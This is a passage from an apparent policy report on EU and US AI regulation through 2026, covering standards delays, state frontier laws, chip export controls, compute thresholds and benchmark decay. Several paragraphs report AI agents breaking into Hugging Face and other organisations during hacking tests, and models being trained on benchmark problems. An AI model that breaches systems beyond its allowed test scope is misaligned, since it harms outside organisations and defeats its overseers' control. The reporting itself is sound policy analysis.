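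The loss is larger if the company has to redo the work. A company that was certified to ISO/IEC 42001 in the hope of satisfying the Act now has to compare its management system with EN 18286 and fill the gaps. A company that devised its own accuracy tests may have to replace them when the relevant standard appears. A competitor that waited can avoid some of this rework by starting with the published standard.

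William Fry advised companies in December 2025 to keep preparing because the amendment might not pass. The advice was reasonable, but companies that followed it probably spent more than those that waited for a delay. No company appears to have published its losses, so it is unclear how many lost money or how much. Some early work remains useful, because a company needs a list of its AI systems and their uses whatever the final standards require.

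### Lost credibility or a better rule?

The postponement resembles the failure Kydland and Prescott described. The EU announced a date, concluded as the date approached that enforcing the duties would cost too much, and moved it. Companies that remember this may prepare less for the next deadline, just as US power companies invested less in states that had reversed an earlier reform.

However, Kydland and Prescott's theory concerns governments that give way because of what private parties have done. Here, the official reasons concerned standards bodies and national authorities. A developer therefore has little reason to conclude that it could defeat the Act by refusing to invest. But it could reasonably conclude that the EU will move a date when standards are missing, and most were still missing in October 2026.

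There were no harmonised standards to enforce in August 2026. Without the delay, national authorities would have had to apply the Act's general wording directly, and might have interpreted it differently. This weakens one argument for the delay, that it prevented authorities from enforcing immature standards. The argument is stronger for the original April 2025 deadline, because meeting it would probably have meant publishing weak standards. The Commission's review had found faults throughout the drafts two months earlier.

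If a weak standard gets through, EU law provides a way to correct it. Parliament or a member state can object that the standard does not meet the law's requirements, and the Commission can then restrict or withdraw its citation. Companies would lose the presumption of conformity that made the standard attractive, without any change to the Act. This makes lock-in less likely than under the US headlamp rule, which wrote the equipment into the regulation. But the procedure depends on Parliament or a member state noticing the fault and objecting.

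Postponing the duties was probably better than applying them on time without standards or authorities. Much of the damage to credibility came from the original timetable, which relied on a committee finishing new and contested work within two years. Whether the EU keeps the December 2027 date will be a better test of its commitment. Legal 500 advises companies not to plan for another extension, since the dates no longer depend on the standards, but the original dates did not depend on them either and the EU still postponed them.

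### Who writes the content of the rules

Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors lobbying, complained to the Ombudsman that a few large companies dominated the drafting of AI standards. The Commission replied that the work needs technical expertise and that companies are the standards' main users. It also cited a survey by JTC 21's inclusiveness group, in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half of the committee's experts.

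Counting experts does not show how much influence each has, and a large company can pay staff to attend more meetings than a charity can. There is some evidence that other groups have influence, though. According to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act*, the consumer organisation ANEC contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning. An organisation for small businesses leads the working group that drafts the quality and risk-management standards, so the industry representatives on the committee are not all from large technology companies.

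Outsiders cannot easily settle the dispute, because the committee's minutes and its experts' affiliations are not public. The Commission said it had no record of the affiliations. In a letter of 30 April 2026, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, European Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho credited the Commission with clarifying its role but wrote that important questions about transparency remained.

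Companies can also shape the rules without joining a committee. Just Security argues that when standards are missing, providers must define an acceptable error rate or adequate human review themselves. If a system later harms someone, courts and regulators will look at the provider's documents, and its definition may become how the law is interpreted in practice.

This is still a prediction for the high-risk duties, because they do not apply until December 2027. Providers also take a risk, since a court may reject their definitions. But the postponement gives them more time to establish their own practices before a standard arrives. A committee looking for workable methods may then adopt what companies already do. The US headlight standard began similarly, by copying what carmakers were already fitting.

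### General-purpose models and the Code of Practice

The rules for general-purpose models, including the large language models behind chatbots, took effect on schedule on 2 August 2025. Providers must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Further safety duties apply to the most capable models, which the Act identifies partly by the computing power used to train them.

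By October 2026 the Commission had not requested any harmonised standards for these models. It relies instead on a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI were among those that signed it that summer. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act.

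The Code was ready in time partly because it did not have to go through the standards bodies, but it has less legal force. Providers can rely on it to show how they comply, but it does not give them a presumption of conformity. The 2026 amendment also removed the Commission's power to give the Code general validity across the EU. Digital Policy Alert's *European Ombudswoman opened inquiry into possible discrepancies* reports that a complainant had suggested using that power, and describes an investigation into whether the Code matches the Commission's guidelines on the Act.

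Signatories therefore have less certainty than they would under a harmonised standard. The Code should also be easier to replace, because a developer that leaves it for a better method does not lose a presumption of conformity. The developer may still have to explain its choice to the regulator.

The Commission could not fine providers of general-purpose models during the first year that their duties applied, but it has had that power since 2 August 2026. Its AI Office can also inspect companies that build AI products on their own models, according to a legal note on Mondaq. In 2025 the Commission estimated that the office's additional work would require 53 full-time staff, and that it could transfer only 15 of them from elsewhere. How seriously companies take the threat of fines will depend partly on whether the Commission hires the other 38.

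### Safety spending and compliance spending

There is little evidence that either set of rules has increased safety investment. Most available figures concern compliance. The Commission estimated that its 2025 proposal would save between €297 million and €433 million in administrative costs, but that estimate does not measure what companies spend on making systems safer. Legal 500 advises companies to list their AI systems, work out which are high-risk and review their contracts with suppliers. This work could improve safety if it led a company to fix or withdraw a dangerous system, but the amount spent on it would not show whether that had happened.

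By 20 November 2026, the Commission had also not finished its guidelines on which systems count as high-risk. Some companies therefore did not know whether the duties would apply to them, which gave them a reason to put off preparing documents that only high-risk providers need.

The Code is a better place to look for safety investment because its safety chapter covers model testing and security. But Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had published safety frameworks before the Code existed, so their current frameworks don't show that the Code changed their behaviour. Meta, which later refused to sign the Code, had also published one. A stronger test would compare the computing power and staff each company devoted to safety before and after the duties began, but companies do not publish these figures consistently.

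OpenAI did not report the RubyGems incident of May 2026, even though it had already signed the Code. Possible reasons are that the scope of the reporting duty was unclear and that the Commission could not yet impose fines.

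## United States: policy reversals, state laws and company conduct

Unlike the EU, which put its dates in a statute and later moved them, the US federal government has set few binding dates for AI developers. Since 2023 it has relied on executive orders, export rules and a voluntary accord, which a President can change without a vote in Congress. California, New York and Illinois, however, have passed statutes. The US record is therefore a rough test of whether companies have more reason to rely on statutes than on executive action.

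### Federal policy since 2023

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report on their largest training runs. President Trump revoked it in January 2025, so any reporting system that a developer had built only for that order lost its purpose.

Republicans then tried to stop the states from passing AI laws. Commonplace's *The Patchwork Myth* recounts that the Senate rejected one attempt by 99 votes to 1 in 2025, and that supporters withdrew a second from the annual defence bill. In December 2025 Trump issued an executive order instead. It created a task force to challenge state AI laws that were more than "minimally burdensome", and threatened to withhold federal broadband money from states that had them. Six months later, the White House had given no sign of taking a state to court or withholding money, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trump tried to block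 states from regulating AI* (2026).

The threat may still have had some effect. Babwah Brennen (2026), in *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*, found that 29 states had enacted AI laws that year by 1 July, compared with 39 by the same date in 2025. The number of laws fell less, from 121 to 109, and many of the new ones concerned child safety or data centres, which the order had exempted. But if broadband money were the reason, the states that held back should have had more of it at stake. On average they did, but the comparison reversed when Babwah Brennen moved California, which was widely expected to pass a law, to the other group.

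In June 2026 the administration intervened in the AI industry, though companies had reason to expect it would leave them alone. An executive order that month adopted a voluntary standard for frontier AI safety, but the Commerce Department also applied export controls that made Anthropic temporarily cut off its latest models, and the White House reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit its next release. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) reports that both restrictions ended within weeks after informal negotiations. It cites legal scholars Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman, who call this "presidential regulation" and consider it less stable than statutes or ordinary agency rules.

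The episode fits the theory that a promise not to regulate is weakest when a danger appears. It also gave developers little guidance about what to invest in, because no statute specified what a company had to show before releasing a model.

On 29 September Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary. Each company is to monitor its models for dangerous abilities, have an internal team check its controls, hire an outside auditor or evaluator, and report the results to an independent board committee. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the agreement names no common auditor or testing method. The companies will instead meet regularly to agree on standards and best practices.

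A company that breaks the accord risks only its reputation. It may still have had good reason to sign, since the elections were five weeks away and voluntary action can reduce the demand for a law, as in the models by Maxwell and colleagues. The meetings could also influence later rules, because if Congress wants a testing standard quickly, the one the companies have already written will be the easiest to adopt.

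### What the state laws require

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has been in force since January 2026. Large developers must publish a safety framework and update it every year. Before releasing a new frontier model, they must also publish a report that includes the results of their catastrophic risk assessments. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* adds that developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent threat to the public. The attorney general can seek civil penalties.

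New York's RAISE Act, which combines incident reporting with an oversight office, takes effect in January 2027. Illinois enacted SB 315 on 6 July 2026. Its main addition is an annual independent audit of each developer's compliance, starting in 2028, according to a summary of a blog post by Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie. The three laws share their scope, definitions and core duties, and Dunne (2026), writing for George Washington University, thinks the states coordinated them.

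Industry groups complain that state laws conflict. Megan Stokes of the Computer and Communications Industry Association told Capitol News Illinois that the cost of complying with them would hurt startups, according to CBS News' *Illinois Gov. JB Pritzker calls for federal AI regulations*. The complaint is less convincing for the three frontier laws than for laws on chatbots and uses such as therapy, where states have taken different approaches. The frontier laws apply only to large developers, and a company that complies with California's has already done much of the work needed to comply with the other two. The burden is also smaller than the number of state laws suggests. Commonplace cites a survey that found 276 AI-related state laws from 2023 to 2025, of which only 33 regulated how private businesses develop or use AI.

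SB 53 gives developers more certainty about what to publish than about how safe a model must be. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) observes that companies must keep their own commitments but that the state has no systematic way to check whether they do. Enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The group's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* (August 2026) adds that no law or proposal then required a developer's safety practices to be adequate for the risk. The group campaigns for stricter rules, but its description of SB 53 matches the duties in the law, and a developer could meet all of them with a weak framework.

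Defenders of this approach argue that nobody yet knows enough to require more. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), which compares the three laws, calls mandated transparency the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Ziosi and twelve others, describes SB 53 as a way to produce evidence for later policy, and says California must still strengthen its capacity to evaluate models. One of the report's writers has since taken a job at Anthropic and one of its advisers at OpenAI, both of which the law covers. Those companies would benefit from a law that leaves the methods to them, though that doesn't make the argument wrong.

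A law of this kind is unlikely to lock in a poor test, because it doesn't prescribe one, but it could lock in weak duties. Ziosi expects California's first decisions, such as how detailed a framework must be and how officials sort incident reports, to shape the state's approach for years. Other legislatures are copying the law before anyone has measured its effects. If its definition of an incident proves too narrow, California, New York and Illinois will each have to amend a statute, and each will have a reason to wait for the others so that the definitions still match.

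### What a new Congress could change

A federal statute could preempt all three state laws. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that Democrats won both chambers in November 2026, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. But any bill needs the President's signature or enough votes to override a veto. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, notes that the administration still wants light regulation. An override takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, according to the podcast host Rob Wiblin. If every Democrat voted for one, it would also need the votes of 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators.

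The bills before Congress differ widely. The FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in June 2026, would require incident reports, safety assessments and independent audits. It would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar propose pausing advanced AI development until a new safety agency exists.

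In November Trahan published a revised outline of the FRONTIER Act that would set a federal minimum and generally let states enforce laws that are at least as protective (Kasanmascheff, 2026, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*). Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. Trahan and Obernolte's earlier draft, the Great American AI Act, would have overridden certain state laws on AI development for three years (Mondaq, 2026, *Congress And State Lawmakers Are Racing To Keep Up With AI*).

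Anthropic has written an AI safety bill and shared it privately with members of Congress. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) reports that the bill would require developers to test their models, publish safety plans and accept regular reviews by registered outside evaluators. The Commerce Department would need a federal judge's approval to block a model, and could seek it only over a near-term danger of mass casualties or very costly damage. No other federal agency could suspend a model. The bill would probably have prevented the restrictions of June 2026 from being imposed the way they were, so it would protect developers from sudden orders as well as regulate them.

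| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Outside audit | Effect on state laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force | Not required | None |
| New York RAISE Act | Starts January 2027 | Not required | None |
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted; audits start in 2028 | Every year | None |
| White House accord | Signed; voluntary | Yes, with no common auditor | None |
| FRONTIER Act, revised outline | Under revision | Yes | Overrides only weaker laws |
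| Anthropic's draft | Not introduced | Regular reviews by registered evaluators | Overrides some laws on disclosure, evaluation and incidents |

A developer can be fairly sure that it will face some duties even if it is unsure which of these measures will last. Suppose it gives the Illinois audit a 50% chance of surviving until 2028 and thinks that, if the law falls, there is a 60% chance that a federal audit duty will replace it. The chance of facing an audit is then 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6, or 80%. In the earlier worked example, investing early was worthwhile once the chance of a rule exceeded about 73%. On those numbers, the developer should start preparing for an audit now but put off any paperwork that only Illinois would accept.

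The federal proposals grew out of the state laws, so a complete break from those laws is less likely. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) describes a June 2026 blueprint in which OpenAI proposed writing the California, New York and Illinois rules into federal law and then overriding the states. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* found that the draft Great American AI Act closely followed the same three laws. According to the Institute for Law & AI, the draft would also have authorised $100 million a year for a federal centre and let it run a system of independent auditors. A veto would leave the state laws in force, so the President would need to compromise with Congress to remove them.

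The state statutes have therefore been the more credible commitment so far, partly because of the same divided government that makes a new federal law unlikely. This record is short because California's law is less than a year old, New York's has not taken effect, and the Illinois audits are more than a year away.

### Computing power: chip exports

Policy on AI chips has changed direction more often than policy on AI models. The Commerce Department controls chip exports through rules and licences that an administration can change quickly, and both the Biden and Trump administrations have done so.

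| Date | Decision | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | The Biden administration issues the AI Diffusion Rule, with licensing requirements for advanced chips worldwide | Tighter |
| Later in 2025 | The Trump administration says it will not enforce the rule | Looser |
| December 2025 | It agrees to let Nvidia sell H200 chips to approved Chinese customers | Looser |
| November 2026 | An interim rule restricts chips for data centres that serve Chinese companies | Tighter |
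| December 2026 | Congressional leaders agree to add three export bills to the annual defence bill | Tighter, if it passes |

The diffusion rule remained in the published regulations, unenforced, until the interim rule formally rescinded it, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). The rule had offered data-centre operators an approved status, so any operator that had prepared an application did so for a scheme that no longer exists.

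The Business Times' *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls* reports that the US government would receive 25% of the revenue in return for permitting H200 sales to China. Licensing records released by a House committee show that by 11 May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia later said it had stopped H200 shipments to China. Doubt about whether the permission would last could explain the lack of deliveries, but so could licence conditions or decisions by the Chinese government.

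The interim rule shows how little time companies may get to prepare. The department issued it on 16 November, and it took effect three days later. Holland & Knight expected immediate disruption for chip designers based in countries such as Israel that had not already received approval. The short notice was probably deliberate, because Chinese companies could have used a longer notice period to rent the computing power before the rule applied.

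These reversals matter for safety because they make any promise of easier export terms for safer chips less credible. If a chipmaker thought there was an even chance each year that those terms would become unfavorable, and could recover almost none of the cost of special circuitry, the effect in Rodrik's model would be like a tax of nearly 50 percentage points on the yearly return. Few projects could earn enough to cover such a tax.

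Supporters of the defence bill want to put the policy in statute so that a President can't trade it away. The bill would include the AI Overwatch Act, which restricts sales of the most advanced chips, the Chip Security Act, which requires location tracking, and the Match Act, which covers chipmaking equipment. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that the last committee chairman whose approval was needed gave it on 3 December. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, but the White House can still press for changes to this one. A year earlier, Nvidia and the White House got another chip measure, the Gain AI Act, removed from that year's bill.

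Even a statute might be less firm than its supporters suggest. Lau and colleagues report that the latest version of the Overwatch Act would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips to China, whereas Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reports a minimum of 18 months. The original bill gave Congress 30 days to block a licence by enacting a joint resolution. The President could veto that resolution, so an administration could still approve a sale unless two-thirds of both chambers opposed it.

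### Did location checks come before the law?

The Chip Security Act is a small test of the claim that a credible prospect of regulation leads companies to invest early. If the claim is right, chipmakers should have started using location checks when the bill began to look likely to pass.

In November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require some overseas cloud providers to verify the location of its chips. Leaders of both parties were then backing chip restrictions in the defence bill. The bill had been before Congress since 2025, and advanced chips already had the functions needed to estimate their location. Nvidia expanded the checks before any law required them, but only once a law had become much more likely.

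Besides a likely law, the company faced pressure over chips reaching China. Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company and a major Nvidia customer, faced allegations that it had helped to supply restricted chips to China. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was about to testify to Congress, and on 1 December he conceded under oath that some chips had been diverted there. Nvidia would therefore have had reason to show that it was tightening its controls even without a bill on location checks. It may also have hoped to persuade Congress that a mandate was unnecessary.

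The announcement is also weak evidence about investment in hardware. A condition in a customer's contract costs little and is easy to drop, unlike new circuitry. The theory of waiting predicts that a company facing uncertain law will first take the steps it can reverse, as happened here. Evidence that chipmakers had paid for tamper-resistant location hardware well before November 2026 would support the investment claim much more strongly.

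### What AI developers did

SB 53 requires developers to follow the frameworks they publish but lets them revise those frameworks. Anthropic revised its own in February 2026, less than two months after the law took effect. It dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate and said it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

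Anthropic had run into its own time-inconsistency problem. A promise to pause is easy to make while a company expects to have the safeguards in time, but hard to keep when its rivals will not pause too. Laws like SB 53 may add to the problem. If the state can penalise a company for breaking its published commitments, the company can reduce its legal risk by promising less. There is no direct evidence that this influenced Anthropic, whose stated condition concerned competitors, but any law that enforces promises companies write for themselves creates the same incentive.

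Americans for Responsible Innovation says that each of the three leading developers, including Anthropic, walked back or worked around its own safety commitments over two years, with no outside standard to stop them. The law's supporters could reply that publishing the frameworks at least makes such changes visible. Competitors, customers and legislators can now compare this year's framework with last year's.

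In the summer of 2026 developers went further and paused some training and testing. In July OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking abilities. OpenAI then paused part of its training for two weeks, according to Axios in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic, whose models had breached three organisations in misconfigured tests, wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted outside hacking tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI paused training of its latest models again in September.

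These pauses took time that each company could have spent getting ahead of its rivals, so they are better evidence of safety investment than a new document. No US statute required them. Anthropic paused some training six months after giving up its general pledge to pause, so a company's written promises were a poor guide to what it would do in an emergency. Because a pause is temporary, it improves long-term safety only if the company uses the time to build better controls.

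### Separating law, incidents and customers

The incidents were probably the main cause of the pauses, which followed them closely. The causes of slower changes, such as hiring security staff or signing contracts with auditors, are much harder to separate. Illinois enacted its audit law on 6 July 2026, and the attack on Hugging Face began five days later. If a developer hired more security staff that autumn, a simple comparison of spending before and after July could not separate the effect of the law from that of the attack.

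Incidents also lead to laws. Wiblin believes the Hugging Face attack and the resignation of an Anthropic researcher did more than anything else to build support in Congress for action. A company that spends more after an incident may be repairing a fault, preparing for a law it expects, or trying to prevent that law, and all three motives would raise spending at about the same time.

Pressure from customers also comes partly from the law. Tam advises businesses that use frontier models to review their contracts with developers because of the new safety and reporting duties, and Baker Botts gives similar advice about Anthropic's draft bill. If a bank then asks its AI supplier for test results, the supplier sees this as customer demand, though the bank might not have asked without the legislation. Investors add another motive. When Anthropic registered to sell shares to the public in November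 2026, almost a third of its filing concerned risks, according to CBS News, but a company has to warn investors about such risks whether or not it spends more to reduce them.

The most useful additional records would be each developer's yearly spending on safety research, model testing, security and outside audits, with the computing power and staff assigned to each. Researchers would need figures from before the laws took effect, and the date each expense was approved, since a security project that appears in the 2026 accounts may have begun in 2024. SB 53 requires developers to disclose their frameworks, assessments and incidents, but not their spending. Anthropic has estimated the computing power it used for safety, but the estimate covers only one week, which is too short to show a trend.

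The Illinois audits may show more clearly whether the law or the incidents are driving investment, because their date was set before the summer's incidents. If the law is driving it, developers should sign up auditors and fix their record-keeping during 2027, even without a serious accident that year. Spending that jumps after each incident and then falls back would suggest that the incidents are driving it. Congress could undermine this test by overriding the audits before 2028, and the White House accord complicates it because its signatories have separately promised to hire outside auditors.

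## Compute thresholds and safety tests: how quickly AI measures go out of date

The US headlamp rule locked in a design that drivers had already relied on for 28 years. The measures used in AI policy are much newer and have gone out of date faster. Legislators use thresholds of computing power to decide which models a law covers, while developers and regulators use tests to find out what those models can do. A law that locked in either kind of measure in 2024 or 2025 could already be failing to serve its purpose.

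### Why legislators chose training compute

Training compute appeals to legislators mainly because a developer can estimate it before anyone can test the model. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) gave several more reasons. A cloud provider can check the total without seeing the model, and a developer that cuts compute to evade a threshold without improving its methods gets a weaker model. The total also tracks spending. They estimated that 10^25 operations cost about $7 million and 10^26 about $70 million, more than most startups or universities could afford.

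The lower figure comes from the EU's AI Act, which presumes that a general-purpose model above 10^25 poses a systemic risk. The higher one appeared in President Biden's executive order and the AI Diffusion Rule, both since dropped, and remains in California's SB 53 and the New York and Illinois laws that share its definitions. Few models exceeded these thresholds at first. As of July 2024, Heim and Koessler knew of only one model officially reported to exceed even the lower figure, although GPT-4 and a few others probably had too.

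Hooker (2024) predicted in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* that fixed thresholds would fail because the relationship between compute and risk was changing quickly. No government had explained why it chose its threshold. The 2023 US order also set a threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences. At least one model exceeded it sixfold without seeming more dangerous than its predecessors. A developer could also avoid the threshold by keeping biological data just under half of the training data.

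Hooker also showed that small models were catching up. On a public ranking of language models, the best scores by models with up to 13 billion parameters (the numbers stored in a model) rose from about 39% to 77% in two years. But compute thresholds count the operations used to train a model, and a small model trained on far more text can use as many as a large one. This evidence against compute thresholds is therefore weaker than it first appears.

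### How better methods erode a threshold

Suppose a dangerous ability took 10^26 operations to train in 2023. If better methods divide the compute needed by three each year, a developer in 2026 needs 10^26 ÷ 3³, or about 3.7 × 10^24 operations, which is below both legal thresholds. The table gives the result for other rates.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Compute needed in 2026 | Time until it falls below 10^25 |
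|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.3 × 10^25 | 40 months |
| 3 times | 3.7 × 10^24 | 25 months |
| 6 times | 4.6 × 10^23 | 15 months |
| 10 times | 10^23 | 12 months |
| 50 times | 8 × 10^20 | 7 months |

Nobody knows which row is closest to the truth. In a February 2026 review for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, Anson Ho found estimates with error ranges running from 1.1 to 300 times a year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives Ho's best guess as 10 times, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) cites three sources that put the gain at about three to four times. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* bases its higher estimate on tracking which models reached each level of ability with the least compute. Ho warns that this kind of method relies on a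 handful of models per level and has sometimes produced absurd results, such as 30,000 times a year.

The calculation also assumes that a better method saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that this is often false. Replacing an older network design with the transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced the compute needed by a factor of 6.3 at 10^15 operations and by a factor of 26 at 3 × 10^16. Two innovations whose savings depend on scale accounted for 88% of the gains the paper measured, on a logarithmic scale. A developer well below the legal thresholds may therefore benefit less from new methods than the yearly averages suggest. However, the experiments stopped at 10^18 operations, and the paper extrapolated from there to 10^23.

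This uncertainty makes it hard to keep a threshold up to date by lowering it on a schedule. A threshold of 10^26 in 2023, cut to a third every year, would by 2026 be 37 times too high if the true gain was tenfold a year, and about three times too low if it was twofold.

### Compute that the thresholds miss

In September 2025, Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* concluded that OpenAI had probably trained its new flagship model with less compute than its predecessor. OpenAI had started from a smaller model and put more effort into post-training, the later stage that teaches skills such as step-by-step reasoning. By the law's compute measure, the newer model would have seemed less worrying. However, the estimate covers only the final training run, and OpenAI probably used more compute to develop GPT-5 than GPT-4.5 when experiments are included. Epoch AI also expected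 OpenAI to return to larger training runs with GPT-6, so GPT-5 may be an exception.

A model's abilities also depend on how much computing it does while people use it. Suppose a model finds a working way into a computer system in 5% of its attempts. If it makes 100 independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95^100, or 99.4%. The extra attempts don't change its training compute. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compares the EU, US and UK regimes and finds that none attaches a duty to computing done during use. In the paper's illustration, an ability that takes 10^26 training operations when a model answers once might take only 10^24 if the model can reason at length or try repeatedly.

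This substitution has limits. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) points out that a model at the level of GPT-4 might be unable to make good use of 100,000 times more computing per task. It also explains that legislators cannot simply count this computing towards the threshold, because the total would depend on how each customer used the model, which the developer cannot know before release.

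The link between compute and ability may also be weakening inside the laboratories. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's internal data from August to October 2026. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR found Anthropic's models improving at about twice their earlier pace. METR was confident that faster growth in compute was not the cause, and attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. It called these figures very uncertain, and they cover tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the improvement. If the figures are right, efficiency estimates based on older models are probably too low for today's models.

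### How far the defence of thresholds holds

Heim and Koessler defended compute as an initial filter to select models for closer examination, without claiming that it measures danger. The safeguards a developer needs would then depend on the results of that examination. The EU's AI Act works partly like this. A developer whose model was trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations must notify the Commission and test the model, but can argue that it poses no systemic risk.

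Testing can clear harmless models above the threshold, but this kind of filter can miss dangerous models below it, because nobody is obliged to examine them. The EU partly addresses this problem by letting the Commission designate models on other grounds, such as their abilities or number of users, though officials would first have to notice them.

The number of models above the threshold is also growing. Longterm Wiki reports that Epoch AI had identified more than 30 above 10^25 by June 2025. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projected 165 by the end of 2028, 81 of them above 10^26. A fixed threshold can therefore come to cover ordinary models that happen to use a lot of compute, while missing efficient ones that have the abilities legislators were worried about.

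Officials can update the compute threshold, but how they should do so depends on its purpose. They should lower it as methods improve if they want to keep catching models with a given level of ability, but raise it if they want to keep catching only the most advanced models. The compute in leading training runs had been growing about fourfold a year when Heim and Koessler wrote. If that growth continued and efficiency tripled each year, two years of updates from 10^25 would give about 1.1 × 10^24 for the first purpose and 1.6 × 10^26 for the second, a 144-fold difference. Heim and Koessler read the EU's AI Act as aiming at the most advanced models, because it defines the abilities that matter by comparison with them. The Commission can change the threshold without a new law, but Ansari still listed it as 10^25 in September 2026.

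Hooker proposed a threshold that moves automatically to cover a set percentage of the models released each year. This would keep the regulator's workload steadier, but a developer could not be sure before training whether the law would cover its model, because that would depend on what its rivals released. The proposal would therefore remove much of the certainty that made compute an attractive measure.

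California's SB 53 places its main duties on developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. The revenue test exempts smaller firms, but it does not extend the law to developers whose efficient models all stay below the compute threshold. A company that has crossed that threshold once remains a frontier developer, so it must keep its safety framework, but it does not have to publish a release report for a new model below 10^26.

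A law that fixed its threshold at 10^25 FLOP in 2024 would now require safety testing for dozens of models, including some well behind the best. It would still catch the largest training runs, and no other measure identifies them as easily before training starts. Crossing the threshold is therefore a good enough reason to make a developer notify the government or test its model, but not to impose an expensive safeguard, because training compute alone is too weak an indicator of whether the model needs one.

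### Tests that models have outgrown

If compute is only a filter, the law depends on tests to show which models are dangerous, and these tests have gone out of date even faster. METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would take. In May 2026, METR warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that its tasks could not give reliable results for time horizons above 16 hours.

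METR's original chart showed the horizon doubling about every four months. At that pace, the horizon grows from one hour to 16 hours in 16 months. CEN and CENELEC needed about eleven months to take their first AI Act standard from public enquiry to citation. A standard built around METR's tasks could therefore have had only a few months of useful life left when it gained legal force.

A law that fixed those tasks in 2025 would still require developers to run them. The results could show, for example, that a model had passed a limit of eight hours. But every leading model would get much the same result, a horizon of at least 16 hours, so a regulator could not tell whether a new model was far more capable than the last and needed stricter safeguards.

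METR has since replaced the tasks. The new set has much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). The full title of the November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), includes the phrase "getting harder to measure". *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing an account in The Information, reports that models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

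Models did worse on the open-ended tasks. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. Models also judged philosophical arguments less well than people did. In November 2026, Epoch AI tried six models on its own office work. According to its *Publications*, none met the standard it expects of an employee, including the two that lead its index of AI capabilities. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from OpenAI and Google data that extrapolations from METR's chart greatly overstate the length of real research tasks that AI can handle.

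These findings are a good reason not to use the time horizon to predict how much of a researcher's job AI can do. They are less reassuring about hacking, because a model can easily check whether an attack worked. A test can therefore overstate a model's general usefulness and still give a fair warning about a specific danger.

### Faulty tests and models that recognise them

A test can also be flawed from the start. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems, was for a time the standard measure of coding ability. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 of its problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of these had faulty checks that rejected correct solutions, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. OpenAI also found that leading models had been trained on some of the problems.

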